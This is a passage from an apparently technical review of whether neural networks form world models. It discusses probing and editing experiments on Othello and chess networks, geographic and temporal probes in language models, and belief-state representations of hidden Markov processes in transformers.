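The networks used much the same representation of the board for both variants of Othello. When the researchers edited a network's representation of the board in one game, directions from a probe trained on the other game worked nearly as well as directions from a probe trained on the same game. In a third variant, with ordinary Othello rules but scrambled names for the squares, the two representations differed only by a rotation.

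Many opening sequences are legal in both games, so the network has to infer which game it is seeing. For a sequence $s$ and a next move $x$, the best prediction is

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}$$

where $g$ runs over the two games, $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$, and the numerator is 1 if $x$ is legal there and 0 otherwise. If both games are equally likely and have 10 and 8 legal moves, a move that is legal in both should get a probability of $0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125$, and one that is legal only in the first should get 0.05.

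Chawla and colleagues found that the network's middle layers represent which game is being played. Changing this representation controlled which set of rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening, while a matched control edit had no such effect. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that state and rules can be separated inside a network, since the moves stayed the same while the rules changed. However, the network was trained extensively on both games, so it could have two lists of heuristics and a switch between them. Ruling this out would require testing it on a game that was not in its training data.

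Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also looked for rules, this time in the original Othello network. They fed it games with three kinds of illegal move: onto an occupied square, onto an empty square without trapping anything, and out of turn. Linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished the three kinds. The size of the change in activations from one move to the next, which can be measured without training a probe, also partly separated legal from illegal moves. In a random pair of one illegal and one legal move, the illegal move produced the larger change 68% of the time.

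But the legality of a move is a conclusion, like the colour of a square, and a list of patterns could produce it too. Cao and colleagues leave open whether pushing the activations towards one kind of violation would make the network produce it.

### Playing to provoke mistakes

An accurate network can still have the rules wrong if its mistakes occur in rare positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such positions in chess. They call a network sound if it never predicts an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves, so one illegal prediction is enough to show that a network is unsound.

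Researchers trained 24 transformers, using six sets of games and four training methods. The networks trained on the largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on test games. Each network then played black in 1,000 games, starting from different ten-move openings, against an adversary that made only legal moves. The adversary won if the network made an illegal move at any point. The strongest adversary chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

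Against the standard network trained on 10 million random games, this adversary won 97.2% of the time. Small error rates would account for some of these losses, since a network that is right on 99.8% of moves would still make a mistake in about 13% of games in which it makes 70 moves. That is close to the 17.2% of games the standard network lost against a harmless opponent, which played the moves the network considered most likely. The adversary had therefore found weaknesses that ordinary play rarely exposes.

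The network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, losing only about 39% of its games to the strongest adversary. But it lost 86.4% when the games began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity think it had seemed robust because strong play leads back to positions like those in its training data.

These tests show that none of the networks has a complete and correct set of rules. A network with a slightly faulty transition rule would also lose, so the tests don't show that the networks have no rules. The failures grow with distance from the training games, which fits learned inference, since it is usually best on common cases. Many of the networks also became very unreliable once a game was longer than any in training, although the rules of chess don't depend on the length of the game. This may not be evidence of learned inference, because networks of this type have separate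 learned weights for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the weights for the later positions.

Balogh and Jelasity also asked whether the board that a probe reads is connected to the moves the network predicts. One of their adversaries chose moves to make the probe as wrong as possible, and it was sometimes worse than the harmless opponent at provoking illegal moves. When it provoked illegal moves from the networks with the largest training sets, only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the probed board. So the probed board was usually accurate enough to show that the move was illegal. The change in activations that would most improve the probe's output was also almost perpendicular to the one that would most improve the predicted move. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the probed board plays no causal role in most of these networks.

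This seems to contradict Karvonen, whose edits to the network's representation of the board did change its moves. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. By the last layer, a network may have finished using the board state and need only the move. Balogh and Jelasity also inferred the lack of a causal role from these comparisons, without editing the representation. Their result about illegal moves is harder to explain in these ways. The correct board state was still in the activations when the network chose an illegal move, so representing the board state doesn't guarantee that the network will apply the rules to it.

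### What an edit to the board can establish

If editing a disc in the board representation changes the predicted moves correctly, then later layers use that part of the representation and map boards to moves roughly as $V$ does. This is evidence against the idea that the network maps transcripts directly to moves.

The edit can't show how the network computes the board from the transcript, because the researcher supplies the new board and bypasses that computation. A network that applied $U$ after every move and one that added up hundreds of guesses would respond to the edit in the same way if their later layers were the same.

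The network may keep inferring the board from the moves rather than storing a record of it and updating that. When Li and colleagues edited a disc at one layer, the next layer partly restored the original, so they had to repeat the edit at every layer up to the last. This makes sense if each layer goes on collecting evidence from the moves, which still imply the original board.

To test the update rule, a researcher would have to overwrite one state and look at the next, as in the watchman example. If the network applies $U$ to its own board, changing a disc after move 20 should affect which discs flip at move 21. Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Karvonen checked only the next prediction. In a transformer, such an edit might fail to carry over because the finished board is computed in too late a layer to be used in computing the next one. A negative result would then show that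 the network doesn't update its board move by move, but the network could still have the rule in some other form.

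## Do language models hold a map of places and dates?

Ordinary text seldom gives a place's coordinates, whereas an Othello transcript determines the board. A language model might still work out roughly where Rome is from sentences that mention it alongside popes, pasta and football. Researchers disagree about whether language models contain a map of the world or only a record of which words go together. In this debate, "world model" means a representation of a state, namely where places are and when people lived.

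### Reading coordinates from names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models only names, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained a linear probe on every layer to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives the $R^2$ of the probes about 60% of the way through the layers, tested on names they were not trained on. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

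| Names | Number | Smallest model (7B) | Largest model (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

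Accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, and adding a question about the place's location to the prompt made almost no difference.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves described how a probe could succeed without a map in the model. Suppose the model has only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe can then compute

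$$\text{latitude} \approx 43 \times [\text{in Italy}] + 62 \times [\text{in Norway}] + \dots$$

and put every city at the centre of its country. The model would know which country each city is in, but the probe would have learned the layout of the countries from the researchers' coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country missing from the training data, then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of the probe's predictions that were closer to the place's true location than the prediction for that place was. Random guesses would score 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed the error, but leaving out a borough of New York raised it to 0.43. The probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right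 but its coordinates wrong. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents the layout, because yes-or-no features for regions that cross borders could have the same effect.

They also found single neurons whose weights resembled the probes' directions. When they gave the smallest model a prompt like "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" and set one such neuron to different values, the model predicted different decades. Switching off another neuron hurt predictions most on sentences such as one calling a city among the oldest in Europe. So the model uses these neurons, though the second looks as much like a feature for "Europe" as a coordinate.

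Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". They "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations underlie a broader causal model used for inference and prediction. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that a correlation with space or time isn't a causal, semantic model.

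### How much is already in the words?

Barenholtz used static word embeddings to test what "superficial statistics" can do by themselves. A static embedding gives each word one vector, a fixed list of numbers computed from a large body of text so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. So "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, ignoring their order.

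He trained the same kind of probe on the same places and historical figures. Depending on the embedding, $R^2$ was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 models, and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. Static vectors therefore fall well short of the Llama-2 models but still contain a lot of geography and history. For example, places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west have vectors closer to the names of American universities.

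Averaging can't tell apart two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is based on the words around links to the article and on the articles linked with it. The next table compares all methods on only the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have these vectors. GloVe is one of the static word embeddings, and Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model than Llama-2-7B.

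| | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By $R^2$, the article vectors match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on dates. But Pythia's median error on places is half theirs. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can cancel out many good ones. Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because they come with the right place or person already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

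### Countries, centuries and continents

Guessing the average coordinates of a place's country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. For historical figures, knowing only the century of death gives an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding. A high $R^2$ on these datasets therefore doesn't require knowing where places are within a country or when people died within a century.

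Barenholtz found that the probes were poor at ordering places within a country or deaths within a century. Within countries, the predicted and true latitudes had a correlation of 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlations for year of death were 0.12 and 0.05. Most of Llama-2's advantage over GloVe comes from predicting the right country or century. Richer word associations could explain that too, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

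However, the way the probe was trained may partly explain the low correlations. It minimizes the total error, most of which comes from differences between countries. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation for latitude within countries rose to 0.55, and it was still 0.46 after he also removed what the averaged static word vectors could predict. So the activations contain more information about position within a country than the first probe found, and those vectors account for only a small part of it.

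Barenholtz also left each continent out of the probe's training in turn and tested the probe on it. With every representation, the probe did worse than guessing the average of the true coordinates. For latitude, $R^2$ fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for Llama-2 and from 0.48 to −0.52 for GloVe. Llama-2's median error for longitude in the Americas was about 152 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between Chicago and Uzbekistan. The probes did better on dates. When he left out one of five periods at a time, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia and negative for all the static vectors.

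The probe's failure to place a continent it wasn't trained on is weaker evidence against a map than it seems. The probe has to learn how the model's layout corresponds to latitude and longitude, and a linear correspondence fitted to four continents may not hold for a fifth, especially since the Earth is round. But the failure does remove a possible argument for a map, because if the probe had placed the unseen continent correctly, the layout could hardly have come from the probe.

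Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even for new names, doesn't show whether Llama-2's advantage comes from a more sophisticated encoding of word associations or from something of a different kind. He thinks his comparisons can't fully separate the two, and he doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. Llama-2 does at least partly meet Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be learned, because a probe on the vectors that enter its first layer, averaged over each name, reached only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude.

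### Why word statistics have the shape of a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why static vectors contain coordinates. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. They assume that for a set of related words, such as months or cities,

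$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(d_{ij})$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two months or cities and $C$ is some function of it. January and March would then appear together as often as June and August, apart from differences in how common the words are. Karkada and colleagues checked this on real text and found that it described months and years well.

Under this assumption, they prove that the main components of the word vectors are waves, like sines and cosines, along the underlying line, circle or map. The two longest waves for the months of the year form a circle. A linear probe can recover the year by combining waves of different lengths, and each shorter wave it includes makes the result more precise.

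The circle of months remained even when they deleted every sentence that mentions two months. Many other words vary with the time of year, so "January" and "February" still get similar vectors if both often appear near "snow". In their model, the season is a latent variable that affects all these words, and the vectors recover it from the words' combined statistics.

This makes the contrast between statistics and a world model less clear than Gurnee and Tegmark assumed. The statistics resemble a map because people write about a world in which nearby places have more to do with each other. Barenholtz's results could therefore mean that static vectors contain a map too, though a blurred one. A blurred map still represents a state, but neither kind of map need play any part in spatial reasoning.

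### A fact, an association or a position

Rome is slightly further north than New York, although its winters are milder. A model could store the two latitudes as separate facts, which it can state but not necessarily compare. It could instead rely on a summary of word associations, such as New York with "snow" and Rome with "olives", and wrongly place New York further north. Or it could represent each city's position and compare the two. A probe might recover roughly the right latitudes in all three cases.

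On the inference reading, the model links a name to associations that are enough to predict a region or a period. On the world-model reading, the name leads to a position, which the model uses to answer spatial questions. Editing the model's internal state could distinguish the two, because there are far more distances than positions. A thousand cities have 499,500 distances between them, and 2,000 coordinates determine them all. If the model computes distances from positions, moving one city inside it should change all 999 of that city's distances. The new distances should also agree with each other, because on a flat map the distances to three cities that aren't in a line fix the new location, and the other 996 must match it. If the distances were separate facts, editing one would leave the rest unchanged.

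### Do models use positions to answer questions?

Some experiments have edited a single fact, such as a person's year of birth. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found a direction for year of birth, and moving the model's activations for a person along it shifted the year the model stated. This doesn't show that the model has a timeline, because it could state a year without one.

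El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 8B to compare two people or places, for example by asking whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They used only people and places whose dates or latitudes the model had stated correctly. With the best prompt, it correctly answered about 75% of comparisons of birth or death years, but only 56% of comparisons of latitude, where guessing gives 50%. When they shifted the second person's activations along the direction for birth or death year, many more answers flipped than with a random direction. For latitude, the effects of the latitude direction and a random direction were more similar.

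The model's knowledge of latitude looks like a collection of stored facts. Probes predicted latitude with an $R^2$ above 0.8, and the model could state it but could hardly use it in a comparison. The evidence for years is better, although El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, even if it was wrong for the new year. Llama 3 8B is small by current standards, and a larger model might compare latitudes well.

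There is more evidence that models use their representations of locations when the prompt describes those locations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports finding a three-dimensional space in a model's activations. When researchers changed an object's position in that space, the direction the model named tended to change with it. But such representations are fragmented, according to *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026). Editing them did shift a model's spatial answers, but relations, orientations and coordinates shared few features, whereas a map should serve all three. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a usable street map that researchers found in a network trained only on taxi routes.

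*Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements about a city identified only by a number. A statement might give the city's distance from Santiago or place it north of Kinshasa. The models were then asked for the city's name, its country and what people eat there. No single distance identifies a city, so a model that answers correctly has to combine several distances with what it knows about other places. But the hidden cities were all major ones, and a model may guess Paris simply because it is famous.

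A model can also do well on the places in its training data without having learned much about space. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. The models reproduced training descriptions best when given coordinates as ordinary text. For areas with no listings in the training data, they did better with an encoding that gives nearby locations similar values, which meant the researchers had supplied some of the spatial structure themselves.

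### Adding a city to the map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) came closest to testing whether one change to a location affects every answer that depends on it. Park trained small transformers from scratch on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. The networks saw each city only as a code like c_0865 and never received its coordinates or any text about it, so word associations couldn't help.

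A network trained on all seven kinds of question learned them all, and a standard plot of its activations looked like a map of the world. Networks trained only on the question about crossing lines failed to learn it, but networks trained on it together with any other kind succeeded. Park suspects that the other questions supplied the coordinates needed to answer it, which would mean that the network reuses positions. Networks trained on two or three kinds of question also had more similar representations than networks trained on one, even when they shared no kind of question. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument about many tasks.

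Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on one kind of question about them. Training on angles improved its answers about Atlantis on all the other kinds of question, but training on distances helped only with distances. Training on distances together with another kind of question gave worse results than training on the other kind alone. When the fine-tuning included distances, a probe trained on ordinary cities misplaced Atlantis, with errors nearly ten times as large as when distances were left out. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location didn't cause the errors.

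So a network can have a map and still learn new distances without putting the new cities on it. Park concludes that a representation can be shared when the network answers questions but not when training changes its weights. This is Wu's distinction between using a representation and acquiring a new one, and it means the failure with distances is limited evidence about the map the network already had. A direct test would replace the activations for an existing city with those for another location and then ask the network all seven kinds of question.

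## Do sequence predictors represent a process or beliefs about its state?

A map of cities needs no rule for how anything changes, because cities stay where they are. Predicting a changing process is harder, because evidence about its state goes out of date. The simplest process of this kind is a hidden Markov model. It moves at random between hidden states and produces an observation at each step. What happens next depends only on the current state. Someone who sees only the observations can't be sure of the state, but can have a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far.

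A network whose activations contain the correct belief state has the result of an inference. It may or may not also represent the process, meaning the rule by which the hidden state changes.

### Updating a belief

Suppose two bakers, Ana and Ben, share a bakery. Whoever bakes today bakes again tomorrow with probability 0.8. Ana burns the bread on 10% of the days she bakes, and Ben on 50% of his. A customer sees the bread but never the baker.

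Let $b(s)$ be the customer's probability that baker $s$ was at work yesterday. To get today's belief, the customer first uses the transition rule to allow for a possible change of baker, and then uses Bayes's rule to take account of today's bread, $x$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(x \mid s') \sum_s b(s)\, P(s' \mid s)}{\sum_{r} P(x \mid r) \sum_s b(s)\, P(r \mid s)}$$

The denominator only makes the new probabilities sum to one. If we collect the products $P(s' \mid s)\,P(x \mid s')$ into a matrix for each possible observation $x$, we can update the belief by multiplying it by the matrix for today's observation and rescaling.

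If both bakers are equally likely at the start, three days might go like this:

| Day | Bread | Probability of Ben before seeing the bread | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burnt | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Fine | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Fine | 0.54 | 0.39 |

On day 2, for example, the transition rule gives $0.83 \times 0.8 + 0.17 \times 0.2 = 0.70$, and updating on the bread then gives $0.70 \times 0.5 / (0.70 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.9) = 0.56$.

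The probability that the baker was Ben depends on both the bread observed and the transition rule. If the bread on day 2 had been burnt, the probability would have been 0.92. If it had been fine but the bakers tossed a coin every morning to decide who baked, the first day would have been irrelevant and the probability 0.36. If they never swapped, it would have been 0.74. A system could still get the correct beliefs without applying the transition rule, by looking them up in a list of histories like the watchman network's.

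### Belief states in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next letter in sequences generated by hidden Markov models. One of these hidden Markov models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters, and each state emits one letter more often than the others. A belief about which state Mess3 is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 sequences can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

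Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear function from the network's 64 final activations to these beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the function on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just an artifact of the regression.

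But the fractal doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond its prediction for the next letter. Suppose Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15, and produces the new state's favourite letter with probability 0.6 and each other letter with probability 0.2. If $b_A$ is the probability of the state that favours A, the chance that the next letter is A is

$$0.26 + 0.22\, b_A$$

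The same holds for the other letters, so the belief is a linear function of the prediction. A linear probe would therefore find the fractal in a network trained to output the prediction, even if the network represented nothing else.

Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose an observer knows where a group starts and has seen only its first bit. The next bit is random either way, but the next two bits must be 00 or 11 if the first was 0, and 01 or 10 if it was 1. The observer's belief about the process's state therefore depends on the first bit, even though the prediction for the next bit doesn't. A network that represented only its prediction for the next bit wouldn't need to distinguish these beliefs in its activations.

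They did distinguish them. Distances between beliefs, as read from the activations, matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The probe recovered the belief state only from all the layers combined, not from any single layer. Shai and colleagues had expected the final layer to lose the distinctions that don't affect the next bit. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation of beliefs, though training tends to produce one.

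They found a posterior, the kind of thing a recognition network outputs. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating. They also point out that the board in a game like Othello is a special case of a belief state, in which the moves leave no uncertainty. The limits of the Othello evidence therefore apply here too, since a probe can find the correct state after every step even if the network never computes each state from the previous one.

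### Does the belief state reveal the generator?

Suppose "Ben" is really two people, Ben and Bill, who burn bread equally often and toss a coin to decide who works each of "Ben's" shifts. The pattern of burnt loaves is the same as before, but after a burnt loaf on day 1, the probability is 0.42 for each of them instead of 0.83 for Ben. A linear function that recovers 0.83 from a network's activations can be halved to recover 0.42, so a researcher who assumed three bakers would get as good a fit as one who assumed two.

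Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given process, and they expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal one. This is reasonable because the minimal predictive states of a process are unique, but it means that the activations reflect the process rather than whatever produced it.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended this to processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. One has a compact description using a single quantum bit, and another has a three-dimensional description that isn't quantum. The quantum bit is only mathematical, since the sequences are ordinary letters and the networks ran on ordinary computers. For both processes, the activations matched the compact description, with similarities between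 pairs of states agreeing at an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for an ordinary model that remembers the last three letters. Recurrent networks gave much the same results as transformers.

In these cases, the vector that the probe recovers summarizes what the past implies about the future, rather than giving a probability distribution over a finite set of hidden states. When a process has a small hidden Markov model, one can read this summary as a belief about hidden causes, but the activations don't require that reading. Finding out how many hidden causes there are, such as whether a bakery has two bakers or three, requires examining the process directly.

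### Where is the transition rule?

The network might still contain a rule for getting from one summary to the next. The update rule is recursive, with each belief depending on the previous one, whereas a transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. Its *attention* heads let each position collect information from earlier ones as a weighted sum with nonnegative weights. A small feedforward network, usually called the MLP, then transforms the result at each position separately.

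Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer handles Mess3. After attention but before the MLP, the activations form a different fractal from the correct one. They match a formula that starts from the belief one would have without any evidence and adds a separate correction for each letter seen so far:

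$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[ P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d) \big]$$

$S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the letter at position $s$. Each letter contributes as though it were the only evidence, and the MLP then transforms the total into approximately the right posterior.

The bakery example shows why the bending is necessary. A burnt loaf by itself raises the probability of Ben by 0.33, a fine one lowers it by 0.14, and each day the effect shrinks to 60% of what it was the day before. For "burnt, fine", the formula gives $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.33 - 0.14 = 0.56$, which matches the exact answer to two decimal places. For two burnt loaves, it gives $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.33 + 0.33 = 1.03$, which is too large to be a probability. The exact answer is 0.92.

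The transition rule does leave a trace in the network. If Mess3 moves to each of the other states with probability $x$, the effect of a letter should be multiplied by $1-3x$ at each step, and the attention weights fell off at about this rate. When $x$ is above one third, this factor is negative, so a letter alternates between being evidence for a state and evidence against it. A single attention head can't reproduce this because its weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head performed worse on such processes, and that adding a second head fixed the problem. These results are hard to explain unless training fitted the weights to the transition rule.

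But the network doesn't apply the rule to its own beliefs. In a one-layer transformer, the finished belief appears only after the MLP, when attention can no longer carry it to later positions, so the network has to compute each belief directly from the letters. The factor $1-3x$ also affects the sizes of the vectors that represent the letters and of those that attention adds up, so changing the rule by hand would probably require adjusting several sets of weights together. It is still unclear how the MLP computes its part of the result, and the formula fits less well when the letters are very informative about the states. On this evidence, the model reading and the inference reading are both partly right, because the weights reflect the dynamics but the network maps evidence directly to conclusions.

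### A network trained on the wrong rule

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) provides a useful comparison for judging how much a network's success at tracking beliefs depends on having learned the transition rule. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction stayed the same from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next with probability 0.95, and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A smaller transformer then learned from scratch to predict this text, without any information about the directions.

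A linear probe on the small network recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. Its best guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the ring and had access to the language model's probabilities. But another network, trained on text that switched to any of the other seven directions rather than only to a neighbour, reached 0.41 and about 52% on the same documents. It tracked the state almost as well despite learning the wrong transition rule, because a direction lasts for about 20 tokens and the text gives plenty of evidence about it. The two networks performed equally well up to the first switch in each document, before knowing the ring could help.

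The ring did appear when Jerpelea averaged the first network's activations for each direction. The averages included only tokens before the first switch, so that no previous direction could affect them. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight points on a circle, the true order fitted these averages best. In the network trained on random jumps, the true order didn't stand out from the others.

So the first network's activations contain information about which states are neighbours, as well as which state is current. This is closer to representing the process than anything a belief probe can find. But neighbouring directions lead to similar futures, so a network that represented only its predictions of what comes next would also give them similar activations. Jerpelea didn't intervene on the ring, so we don't know whether the network uses it.

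### Processes the network has never seen

In all these experiments, training could build the transition rule into the weights. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave already trained language models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, written as strings of the letters F, Q and V. The researchers designed 30 of these hidden Markov models, which are therefore unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. Any information about the rule had to come from the 20,000 letters in the prompt.

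The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model. For many of the processes, though not for Mess3, as expected, the activations held more information about the beliefs than the correct next-letter probabilities did.

These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models letters drawn independently at random, with no hidden process to infer. For most of the processes, a probe could still recover much of the belief that the last few letters would have implied if the process had produced them. Part of the score therefore comes from a record of recent letters, which the probe converts into a belief. Sequences from the real process usually gave higher scores, and the size of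 this advantage varied across processes roughly as the theory predicts.

The interventions are stronger evidence. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But because they replaced the belief at every position, the models didn't have to carry it forward. A belief also contains the next-letter prediction, which alone may have caused the change. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

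A model could also predict these sequences without inferring a transition rule, by finding earlier places in the prompt where the same few letters occurred and checking what came next. The largest model typically did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Even a model that does update beliefs needn't use a separate rule. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a transformer that could update beliefs using counts of the pairs and triples of letters in the prompt, without forming the update matrices. This is a mathematical construction, so it shows that the method is possible but not that trained models use it.

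### Networks trained to do Bayesian inference

Prior-data fitted networks are explicitly designed to amortize Bayesian inference. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) start with a prior over tasks, such as a distribution over smooth curves. They repeatedly draw a new curve from the prior, take some points on it, hide the height of one point, and train a transformer to predict that height from the other points.

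The network never receives the prior itself, only samples from it. But its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D),\; q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of visible points, $x$ is the location of the hidden one, $p$ is the correct Bayesian prediction, $q_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two agree. If the network is flexible enough and training finds the minimum, its predictions are therefore exactly the Bayesian ones.

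In practice they came very close. For Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves for which the exact answer can be calculated, the network's averages and error bars were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones. With a more complicated prior that has no exact formula, the network was more accurate than two standard approximations, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar match on a different statistical problem, using simple priors with known exact answers.

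Müller and colleagues emphasize that their method predicts new data directly, without first computing a posterior over tasks. The network might still form something like a posterior internally, since training doesn't prevent it. But as with other amortized inference, accurate answers aren't evidence that the network contains a separate model.

### Can one agent simulate the other?

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined more than the outputs of the recurrent networks they trained. They used 14 kinds of task for which the optimal Bayesian strategy is known, such as predicting the flips of a coin with an unknown bias or choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

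To compare their internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Treat each agent as a machine whose state changes with every input. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a function $\phi$ that translates the states of $N$ into states of $M$ and meets two conditions:

- If an input takes $N$ from $s$ to $s'$, the same input takes $M$ from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(s')$.
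- In corresponding states, the two machines give the same output for the same input.

Mikulik and colleagues trained a small neural network to serve as $\phi$ and measured how closely the states and outputs agreed. The optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks didn't always simulate the optimal agents accurately. They think this is because the networks keep distinctions that don't matter for prediction. When predicting a coin, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, with a count of two heads and one tail, but a network may be in a different state after each. A function can map both of the network's states to that count, but it can't map the count back to two different states.

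The direction that worked can't distinguish a network that counts heads and tails from one that has memorized every sequence. Memorizing every sequence amounts to having a table with a separate state for each possible sequence of flips and the right prediction stored next to it. An agent that counts simulates this table perfectly, because each sequence has a count and adding a flip changes the count correctly. The other direction would distinguish the two, since the table can't simulate the counter, but the trained networks sometimes fell short there.

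A related problem is that, on the slot machines, untrained networks' states could often be translated into the optimal agent's about as accurately as trained networks' states could. A random recurrent network tends to reach a different state after every history, so a flexible $\phi$ can compute the optimal agent's state by itself, much as flexible maps found algorithms in random language models. The untrained networks still failed the second condition because their outputs were wrong.

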